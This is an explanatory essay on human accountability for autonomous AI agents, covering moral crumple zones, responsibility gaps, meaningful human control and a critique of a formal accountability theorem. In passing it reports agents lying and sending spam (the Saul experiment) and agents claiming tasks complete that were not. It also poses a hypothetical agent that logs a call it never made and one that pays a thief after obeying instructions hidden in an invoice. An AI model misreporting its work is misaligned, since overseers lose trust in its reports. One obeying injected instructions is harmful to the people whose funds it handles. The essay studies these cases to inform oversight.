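# Can people remain accountable for highly autonomous AI agents?

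## What it means for a person to be accountable for an agent

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, and that chooses at least some of the steps itself. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to decide what to do with its answer, an agent sends the email or makes the payment itself. Agents are too fast and too numerous for people to check what they do, yet lawmakers and companies still expect some person or firm to answer for their actions. Whether anyone can do that depends on what answering for an agent involves.

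A 2026 experiment shows the parties to such an arrangement. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how Bottleneck Labs built an agent named Saul on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and gave it a small iPhone app to run as a business. The company also gave Saul a Mac with administrator passwords, an email address, a bank account with $250 in it and a card with another $100. Saul's entire goal was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Over 24 hours it made 1,129 tool calls, about one every 77 seconds. By the company's own account, Saul lied, sent spam and brought in no new revenue.

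The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. A developer builds the model or the agent. Bottleneck Labs was the principal and the deployer here, and it also built the agent, using a model developed by OpenAI. These roles often fall to different parties. For example, a dentist might rent a booking agent from a software firm, which runs it on a third company's model. The dentist is then the principal, and the people who know most about how the model behaves do not know she uses it.

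How much the dentist can answer for also depends on how much she leaves to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on demand |
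| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs, with an emergency off-switch as the only control |

Autonomy in this sense differs from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. The reverse is true of an agent that has a browser and a bank card but must ask before each step. Developers and deployers can adjust both. The same model can run at level 2 or level 5, so when a level 5 agent does harm, someone has usually chosen to let it run that way,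 and others can ask them why.

### What accountability requires

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face good or bad consequences.

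The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing records is not enough, because no particular body has to read them or ask about them. Nor is consulting people beforehand, because accountability concerns past conduct. The possibility of consequences matters even if the forum never imposes any, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which a company can have or claim without answering to any forum. In this looser sense, people call an organisation accountable because they approve of how it behaves.

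In politics, voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each delegate is accountable to whoever gave them the task. An AI agent at the end of this chain can't be accountable in the same way. It can produce an explanation, but the explanation may be wrong, and a fine or dismissal means nothing to it. The person or firm that delegated the task to the agent therefore has to account for the agent's conduct as part of their own.

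People often use "accountable" to mean that someone caused a harm, deserves the blame, must pay, or was in control. These come apart easily. Suppose a small hotel's booking agent cancels thirty valid reservations overnight:

- A guest's oddly formatted email set off the error. She helped to cause it, and that is her whole part in the affair.
- The receptionist on the morning shift takes the anger of thirty families, though she has nothing to do with the booking system. She has the blame.
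- The hotel's insurer must pay for rooms elsewhere. It has the liability, and nobody thinks it did anything wrong.
- The data centre that hosts the agent could have cut the power at any moment. That is control, of a crude sort, and no one will ever ask about it.
- A manager who joined the hotel a week later has to explain the cancellations to the owners, take their questions, and perhaps lose her bonus if her answers are poor. She is accountable. She did not cause the error, could not have stopped it, owes the guests nothing personally, and nobody blames her.

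The distinction between having to answer for an outcome and being to blame for it matters most for agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) illustrates it with a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. Over a week, the agent repeatedly declines a student's requests for supervision. The student can demand an answer from the leader whether or not she knew. She might justify the pattern by showing that her deadlines really did come first. Or she might excuse it by showing that, although her instructions should have set students apart from routine requests, she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. She may be to blame only if she can do neither. Who should compensate the student is a separate question, which the paper leaves open.

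### The moral crumple zone

The new hotel manager is accountable in Bovens's sense, but there is something hollow about it, and it is worse when she also takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this situation a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal force of a system's failure, despite having only limited control over what the system did. This protects the technological system's reputation for soundness and draws attention away from the people who exercise their own control through it, such as its designers and managers.

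The operators in the accidents Elish studied, including one at a nuclear plant and one involving an airliner, did make mistakes, but they had only limited control. Automation divides control among many people and the software itself. Designers decide what the operator can see, managers decide which repairs can wait, and software does the work until the rare moment when it hands over to the operator. Responsibility still stays with whoever sits at the controls, as it did before automation. This is unjust because the operator's share of the blame is larger than their share of the control.

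Blame can be misplaced in this way without anyone intending it, so Elish treats it as more than scapegoating. But it is not inevitable. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the machine's software and its manufacturer. The technicians could notice the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had been working for months before the story became public. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and accounts of them by officials and mostly American media. Elish uses it to explain how blame can be misplaced, but doesn't estimate how often this happens, and considers public blame rather than legal liability.

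The pattern applies readily to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take. A nurse is the human in the loop, the person who must approve an action before it happens, and she takes the blame for not catching the error.

More recent writers have looked at what such a person does when nothing goes wrong. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that systems reputed to be autonomous often depend on unseen corrections by annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts, and that this arrangement exposes those workers to liability. A policy brief from George Mason University (2026) calls this work "invisible by design".

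At a café in Stockholm, for example, the AI safety company Andon Labs gave an agent built on Google's Gemini a $21,000 budget and put it in charge of hiring and ordering. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on some days the agent ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The baristas improvised to keep the café running, and any customer with a complaint would presumably have taken it to them. When people quietly fix an agent's mistakes, the agent looks more dependable than it is, so they look more careless when they fail to fix one. This argument is strongest for people who both repair and approve an agent's work, like the nurse. Annotators also do plenty of unseen work, but they are so far removed from any particular incident that few people would think to blame them.

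### When blame reaches nobody

The opposite failure occurs when nobody can be found to answer for what an agent did. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) identifies this failure in software companies where agents write code and an automated pipeline tests and releases it. Every change receives a formally correct approval, but the agents produce changes faster than people can verify them, and nobody has both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it. In Romanchuk and Bondar's view, this involves no deviation from procedure and follows whenever output exceeds what humans can check.

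Medsker and Virmani's "accountability vacuum" is broader, with three causes: no one party controls the whole chain of events, agents act before anyone can step in, and existing legal and ethical norms presuppose human decisions that come one after another. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) adds a cause in the wording of rules. If regulators write about agents as things that decide or understand, accountability drifts towards a subject that does not exist. (The paper calls this a moral crumple zone too, which stretches the term. Elish's crumple zone is a human being who gets hurt.)

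Some philosophers go further and argue that no human could fairly be held responsible for certain harms caused by machines, which they call a responsibility gap. The vacuum in the software pipeline is a more ordinary problem, because a manager could shrink it by slowing the agents down.

Both failures can arise from the same approval. A reviewer who approves code he had no time to read is in a responsibility vacuum as long as nothing breaks. If something does break, he is in a crumple zone because his name is on the approval.

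### When accountability is meaningful

Naming a reviewer makes him accountable only if he could have known enough about what the agent was doing, could have acted in time or set limits beforehand, can give a true account afterwards, and faces consequences in proportion to the control he had.

To be accountable for an agent, a person needs both knowledge and the power to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something needs doing and have enough causal influence to do it. They warn that poor designs make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

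Acting in time cannot mean checking every step, because a person who approved each of Saul's 1,129 tool calls would have been running the business themselves. Baum and colleagues therefore have the principal do much of the work before and after the agent runs. Beforehand, she sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should consider and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, she reads what happened and revises the instructions.

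Saul's one-line goal had none of this. By contrast, a test that Andon Labs began on November 30, 2026 did have rules. Three current models each ran five businesses without human help, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules included no cold outreach, easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The rules did not make the businesses profitable, since all 15 lost money, but a principal who has forbidden cold outreach can cite that rule when answering to a stranger who receives spam. If the agent spams people anyway, Baum and colleagues would expect the provider to answer for it, because the provider's system failed to hold the agent to reasonable instructions.

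A true account of what an agent did needs some source besides the agent. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* even urges policymakers to drop agents' self-reports and trust only records that the surrounding infrastructure captures as events happen.

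*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that the people who answer for an organisation's results need both room for discretion and a reason to fear punishment. People in moral crumple zones fear punishment but lack the discretion. Consequences should also be proportionate for senior people. An executive who moves agents from level 3 to level 5 to save on staff has made the most important decision, and an inquiry that can only lead to the night-shift reviewer's dismissal does not hold her accountable for it.

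Official guidance can set a lower standard. Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists "making humans meaningfully accountable" among the framework's four dimensions. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, that means defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. A checkpoint gives someone the chance to act in time but not the knowledge to act well, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many repeated requests, can cause them to miss that chance. The framework's separate advice to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data comes closer to what the reviewer needs.

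### People and firms as principals

The principal may be a firm. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and say that extending it to institutions would take further work. Bovens is more helpful here because public bodies have long posed the same difficulty. He discusses it as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whose it was.

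Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide who answers for an organisation's conduct. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor, without asking which individuals did what. It can call the person at the top, who takes the blame publicly and then questions subordinates internally. It can pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks is appropriate only in special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which he considers the fairest, though the forum must then work out what each person did.

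The choice changes the result of the four-part test. Suppose a bank runs thousands of agents. One team reads the logs, another sets spending limits, a third handles complaints, and the bank can pay for the damage. The bank as an organisation may meet all four conditions even if no single employee knows or controls half of this, while the clerk who pressed "approve" may meet none of them. Conversely, an employee who quietly connects an agent to the company's accounts knows what she has started and her employer may not, though it can still answer for how easily she did it. An individual who rents an agent to manage her savings has no such teams. She can set the goal and withdraw the passwords, but she depends on the provider for any record of what the agent did.

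A firm that passes the test can still treat its own employees unfairly. The bank may fully explain its actions to the regulator, pay the fine, and then dismiss the clerk at a disciplinary hearing that no outsider attends.

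## The philosophical argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

The dismissed clerk's bank could at least answer for what happened. In a responsibility gap, nobody can answer for the harm, because the firm and the machine's makers had no more control over it than the clerk did. If such gaps exist, a rule that names an accountable person for every agent will only supply someone to blame in those cases.

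### Matthias's argument

The argument dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. In outline it runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over what brought it about.
2. She is responsible only if she also knew the relevant facts, and so could foresee what would follow.
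3. Once a learning machine is at work, neither its maker nor its operator can control or predict its particular actions.
4. So no person is responsible for those actions.

The first two premises fit the way people already treat ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what a device will do, and by using it as directed she takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. Similarly, a householder who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

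Matthias illustrates the third premise with lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum, but the system must make mistakes to learn, and nobody could have predicted or prevented this one.

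Matthias rejects human supervision as a remedy. He argues that a supervisor cannot correct a machine that has better information or reacts faster, and that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every output. He also thinks society will not give up such machines.

Many of today's agents run on models that stay fixed between releases, so they don't learn on the job as the lifts do, but they can still be hard to predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that opacity and complexity also make a system hard to predict, and that even organisations that use little AI can produce responsibility gaps. An agent with a browser and an open-ended goal will sooner or later encounter a situation that nobody tested.

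### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

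If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. If the weapon also learns from experience, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepts a risk, as he does when he fires long-range artillery that may land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons, but thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible once machines really choose their own targets. The machine itself can't be punished because it cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to bear the responsibility themselves.

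Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use these weapons. Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Her consent makes this fairer than a moral crumple zone, but it gives her no more control over the robots. A company that names a "responsible executive" for its agents may be doing much the same thing.

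### Control and the earlier choice to deploy

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been unable to brake in time, but nobody excuses him, because he was in control when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing: a person is responsible for something he could not control because it traces back to an earlier choice he did control. By the same reasoning, a deployer who chose to give her agent an email account is responsible for its four-hundredth email, even though she did not control that email. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reason like this about a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about the engineers who built the car, who have less say in such decisions.

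Those who think there is a responsibility gap can reply that the drunk driver did something wrong when he set off. A deployer who tests an agent, restricts its permissions and uses it for work that it does better than people has done nothing wrong, so the harm cannot be traced to an earlier fault. This seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because it limits the gap to harms caused by agents whose deployers were careful.

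Tracing also needs someone who made the choice. If one department buys the agent, another sets its permissions and a third writes its goal, it may be that none of them did anything comparable to getting behind the wheel. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* calls places where responsibility disappears "ethics sinks", and argues that they result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it. On that view somebody did make a choice, but it was about the organisation rather than the agent.

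### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The foresight premise can mean that a person must foresee the particular harm, or only harm of that kind. Someone who leaves the gate to her swimming pool open knows that children drown in pools, even though she cannot know which child will wander in or when. She could protect any child who might wander in by latching the gate.

Matthias dismisses a similar idea. He writes that even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their optimum, this doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But the pool owner has no guarantee either, and her having a reason to fit a latch is enough for people to ask why she didn't.

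Baum and colleagues strengthen this reply with work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. The philosopher David Shoemaker had objected that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, and that she has no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener distinguishes the opportunity to respond at the moment of action from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. The principal of an agent often has only the earlier opportunity.

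The weak point is that a kind of harm can be defined too broadly. If "the agent may do something harmful" counted as a kind, the deployer would be responsible for any harm the agent caused. A sensible limit is that the kind must be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. "The agent may make mistakes" is too broad, but "the agent may obey instructions hidden in a document" is narrow enough, since a deployer can restrict what the agent may do after reading a document. Agents may also cause kinds of harm that nobody has yet described, and for those the foresight premise still holds.

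### Whether the remaining gap matters

These two objections do not address harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone needs to worry about them. He imagines an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify or reduce its risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not predict what it would do. Any believable responsibility gap must therefore exclude harms caused by carelessness or malice.

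Königs uses this to answer the most common fear about gaps, that people who escape blame will stop taking care. If gaps arise only where people have been careful, the careless still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. He also rejects Sparrow's claim that killing when no one is responsible disrespects the enemy. He thinks an army that had to choose between sending a message of respect and saving one life should obviously save the life.

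In his 2021 paper, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that a gap exists. A podcast interview with him, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, covers three "faces" of responsibility: attribution, accountability and answerability. In the philosophical literature, these usually concern whether an act reflects on a person, whether others may blame her for it, and whether she owes them reasons for it. Accountability here is narrower than in Bovens's definition. The research-group leader owed her student reasons whether or not she deserved blame, so an argument about blame alone cannot show that no responsibility remains.

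Defenders of the gap have replied in different ways. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne argues that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about the word "gap". Königs had already said that if the word means a problematic absence of responsibility by definition, then he is claiming that no gaps exist.

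John Danaher's 2016 argument for a retribution gap is harder to dismiss. People want to see someone punished after a serious harm, but when a machine caused the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Königs reports that Danaher thinks even negligence is not enough to deserve retribution, so the gap remains even when an engineer was careless. Danaher fears that people will lose trust in the law, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite him on the danger that people will look for a scapegoat. The likely scapegoat is a human operator in a moral crumple zone.

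Königs replies that the law can still punish careless people to deter others, which may satisfy some of the desire for retribution, and that society should not cater to that desire any further. He may be right, but Danaher is partly predicting how people will behave, and disapproving of the desire won't make it go away. Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that such gaps are sometimes welcome.

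Königs concedes the weakest point in his argument, which is that with a technology this new, it is hard to say how much care is enough, so people will sometimes get more blame than they deserve and sometimes less. He calls this a difficulty in finding out who is responsible, not a case of no one being responsible, though a victim may not notice the difference. Other philosophers have compared AI failures to the collapse of a bridge, for which nobody is to blame if everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the standard for reasonable precautions has yet to be set for AI, and that if engineers set it alone, they may in good faith clear themselves of faults that the public would not excuse.

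### Four gaps, and what money can fill

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. Damages serve a different function in each.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What damages can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Compensate the victim, without showing that anyone did wrong |
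| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her reasons to the people affected | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis that she reached with an AI system | Nothing |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public forum | A welfare agency whose contractor will not say why its software failed | Nothing, unless a lawsuit forces disclosure |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of a system | Give firms a reason to take care, if damages are large enough to hurt |

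Compensation therefore closes part of the first gap and creates pressure to close the last. Legislators can guarantee compensation through strict liability, which makes a firm pay even if it was not careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability alone. A rich company can treat damages as a running cost, and no court will punish risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm.

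The table also shows a limit of Königs's argument, which concerns blame. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution, and so isn't to blame, can still be unable to tell an injured person why the machine did what it did.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical theory with two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the whole arrangement of people, software and organisation must respond to the relevant human reasons, and would behave differently if those reasons were different. The second, also called tracing, is that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system must understand what it can and cannot do, recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it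 does, and be able to live up to that responsibility. The drunk-driver argument is used to find such a person after a harm, whereas under this theory designers must make sure beforehand that there is one.

This differs from control in the engineer's sense. Staff at the data centre in the hotel example could cut the booking agent's power, but none of them knows or cares which reservations are valid. By contrast, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think an unsupervised driverless car might meet both conditions if it kept to a dedicated lane with signs it could read.

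The theory does not specify whose reasons count, or which ones. A car may brake and merge perfectly without following its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues think agents typically go wrong this way. In their example, a research-group leader's agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time for a reason that is sensible in isolation, until the confidential work has spread further than she would have allowed. The theory also gives more guidance on how to build a system than on who should answer for a badly built one.

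### Preparing for acts instead of reviewing them

Baum and colleagues (2026) try to give both answers in their account of anticipatory oversight. In their account, the reasons that count are those that come with the principal's role, such as a supervisor's duty to her students, and the principal writes them into the agent's instructions before it starts.

On this account, the duty itself is to prepare. A surgeon must guard against harm in the operating theatre and a driver against collisions. In the same way, the principal of an agent must set and revise its terms to guard against the harms it may do. After a harm, the main question is whether those terms were good enough for someone in her role, and it matters less whether she could have foreseen or stopped the act.

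Baum and colleagues argue that the principal owes an answer for the harm even if she did everything right. They call this strict moral answerability. Matthias's argument is vulnerable to this reply because he uses "responsible" in two senses. In the first, a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs. In the second, she is someone whom others can rightly resent or praise. The reply needs only the first sense. Baum and colleagues expect too much responsibility rather than too little, since the principal and the provider may each owe a full account of the same harm.

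An explanation without blame will not satisfy the people Danaher has in mind. Baum and colleagues also admit that written terms and inspection records can become mere show, and that a principal without time and good tools will fail at the job. They conclude that high-risk uses should wait until a provider can build an agent that keeps to its terms and leaves records a person can read. Their account does not yet cover agents that negotiate with one another.

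### Ten thousand good tasks and one bad one

Suppose a letting agency has an AI agent pay contractors' invoices from an account that also holds tenants' deposits. The provider has warned the agency that the agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents. The agent pays 10,000 invoices correctly. The next one contains a false notice that the contractor has changed banks, and the agent sends $40,000 to a thief.

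The good record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the tasks were independent and alike, an agent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 of them without a failure. And if none of the earlier invoices contained a hidden instruction, the record is no evidence of how the agent handles one.

Matthias's argument implies that nobody is responsible for this payment, because nobody controlled or foresaw it. But he allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. This provider did advertise the danger, and Sparrow holds that responsibility then passes to whoever deploys the system despite the warning. So even Sparrow, a leading defender of the responsibility gap, would struggle to find one here, unless the agent were so autonomous that the comparison with artillery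 no longer held.

Tracing leads back to the agency's decision to let the agent make payments, and to every later month in which it left that permission in place. The lack of earlier problems doesn't excuse the agency, just as a drunk driver isn't excused by having got home safely a hundred times before. Whether the agency was at fault depends on how it responded to the warning, which was specific enough to suggest the precaution of ringing the contractor before paying into a new account. If the agency took no precaution, it is in the same position as Königs's negligent engineer, and there is no responsibility gap.

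Suppose instead that the agency did require a call, and the agent recorded one that it never made. The agency may then be blameless. The provider has to answer for an agent that broke a reasonable rule, but if the provider was careful too, perhaps nobody deserves blame, which leaves a real but small culpability gap. An insurer can replace the deposits. Whether or not the agency was at fault, it still owes the tenants an explanation of why their money sat in an account that software could empty.

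The warning may also have gone to the wrong person. If the technician who installed the agent read it but the branch manager who set the payment limits never saw it, neither meets the tracing condition of meaningful human control, because neither had both the knowledge and the power to act on it. The agency could have brought the knowledge and the power together, so it is the natural party to hold accountable. With more firms in the chain, there may be no such party. A recent accountability theorem concerns when responsibility divided in this way can no longer be allocated.

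## A theorem on when responsibility cannot be shared out

Philosophers have argued about the responsibility gap mostly from cases. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter with a proof. Their theorem sets a level of autonomy above which, they argue, no division of responsibility among the people and agents involved can be legitimate. A company could in principle calculate that level for its own system. They liken the result to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can meet a short list of fairness conditions at once, but say theirs holds only within their model. The last step of the proof is simple algebra and is correct, but most of the problems are in the earlier steps.

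### Autonomy and the feedback loop

The theorem applies only to groups that contain a feedback loop with at least one person and one agent in it. For example, a pharmacist might have an agent that orders stock every night. Each morning she sees what has arrived and changes the stock targets, and the agent adjusts its next order accordingly. The two form a feedback loop because each influences the other.

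Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy in four ways, but only two affect the result. Executive autonomy is the proportion of the agent's actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in the agent's beliefs that nobody could work out from the supervisor's beliefs. It is 0 if the pharmacist's beliefs fully determine the agent's, and 1 if the pharmacist's beliefs reveal nothing about the agent's. Compound autonomy is the product of the two, so if the ordering agent scores 0.9 and 0.8, its compound autonomy is 0.72.

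### The axioms and the proof

For each type of outcome, every member of the group gets a share of responsibility between 0 and 1. The agents can hold shares too. Tibebu and Shemtaga then lay down four axioms, or conditions that any legitimate division must meet:

- Attributability: a member can have a share only if its actions affected the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew at the time.
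- Non-Vacuity: at least one share must reach some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

Now suppose the pharmacy runs out of insulin because of the way the pharmacist and the agent reacted to each other. The proof goes like this:

1. Only the pharmacist and the agent can have a share, because the proof concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects.
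2. The pharmacist can predict the tenth of the agent's actions that follow her wishes. Of the other nine-tenths, she can predict the fifth that rests on beliefs she shares. That makes 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, which is 1 minus the compound autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that she can't foresee the shortage with a probability above 0.28, and they apply the same limit to the agent.
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, neither share can exceed 0.28, so together they come to at most 0.56.
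4. Completeness requires a total of 1, so 0.44 of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

In a loop of *n* members, the shares can total at most *n* × (1 − compound autonomy). This maximum falls below 1 when compound autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon. For two members, the threshold is 0.5. If there are several agents, the formula uses the lowest compound autonomy among those in such loops. The contradiction does not depend on Non-Vacuity.

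The paper's examples are invented, and the theorem applies to none of them as first described. In a hospital, two AI systems and a physician form a loop with a compound autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667 for three members. A trading firm with eight agents comes closer to the same threshold, at 0.621.

### The drunk driver's share

The Foreseeability Bound is much stricter than its name suggests. Suppose a drunk driver knows she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on her way home, and she does kill someone. The axiom still caps her share of responsibility at 0.001, and since nobody else was involved, the remaining 0.999 is assigned to no one. This case involves no AI agent or feedback loop. Most serious harms are improbable on any one occasion, so the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness will often conflict at any level of autonomy.

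Tibebu and Shemtaga base the axiom partly on the tort law idea that a defendant's liability should scale with the probability that she caused the harm. But a court estimates that probability after the harm has happened, and the axiom mistakenly uses the probability of harm beforehand. The chance of a death may be tiny when a drunk driver sets off, but once a cyclist is dead, the probability that she killed him may be close to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga also appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", but this doesn't excuse the driver, because she could have taken a taxi.

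The same problem affects their second result, that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. They construct one by giving each member a share in proportion to its foresight, which works only if the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. For a rare harm they usually won't. Tibebu and Shemtaga get round this by appealing to the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. They read the test as dividing up all the responsibility for a harm. However, Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation, which the test addresses, from legal responsibility and final liability. The test can show that someone was a cause of the harm, but it doesn't determine what percentage of the responsibility is hers.

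### Whether responsibility comes in shares

Under Completeness, responsibility is a fixed quantity, so one person's share leaves less for everyone else. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Bovens in support, but his definition of accountability doesn't divide it into shares. Under that definition, two officials can each owe an audit office a full explanation of the same failure.

Other formal work defines responsibility without dividing it into shares. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she could have prevented it whatever the others did. In their example, launching American Minuteman missiles requires an order from the President, after which two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles launch, the President and both officers are responsible, because any one of them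 could have stopped it.

Gaps can still occur in this approach, but for a different reason. If the President orders a launch and it fails because neither officer turns their key, nobody is responsible for the failure, since nobody could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no decision in which everyone can see what has happened so far is free of gaps only if every possible course of events includes a moment when one party could have settled the matter either way. A dean who could decide a question herself but hands it to a committee stays responsible for the answer, while no individual committee member is. A deployer who lets an agent make a decision she could have made herself is in much the same position.

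This definition errs in the other direction. A reviewer who approves a thousand actions a day could have refused them all, so he counts as responsible for any harm they cause, and he is back in the moral crumple zone. For cases where people can't see everything, Naumov and Tao discuss also requiring that a person know how to prevent the outcome. This excuses someone who draws the short straw, but not the reviewer, who knows that refusing everything would prevent the harm.

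Having several responsible parties can even be the aim. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example in which six factories must each dump waste into one of three lakes. Each lake has four factories on its shores, and its fish die only if all four dump there. If one AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three, either agent could keep every lake safe by spreading its own waste evenly. Both are therefore responsible if any fish die, and each is a safeguard against the other's mistakes. However, outsiders may find it harder to tell who should be held accountable. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when two parties make a decision, the only way to avoid this problem is to let one of them decide alone.

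### Adding members to the loop

The threshold rises with the size of the loop, which has some odd results. In the table, the ordering agent's compound autonomy stays at 0.72 and only the number of members changes.

| Members in the loop | Threshold | Most the shares can total | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.12 | None |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.80 | None |

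The pharmacist could thus get below the threshold by passing the agent's orders through two colleagues who understand the agent no better than she does. The colleagues would have to stand between her and the agent, because the formula uses the smallest loop in the group. In practice, though, extra people usually make the problem of many hands worse.

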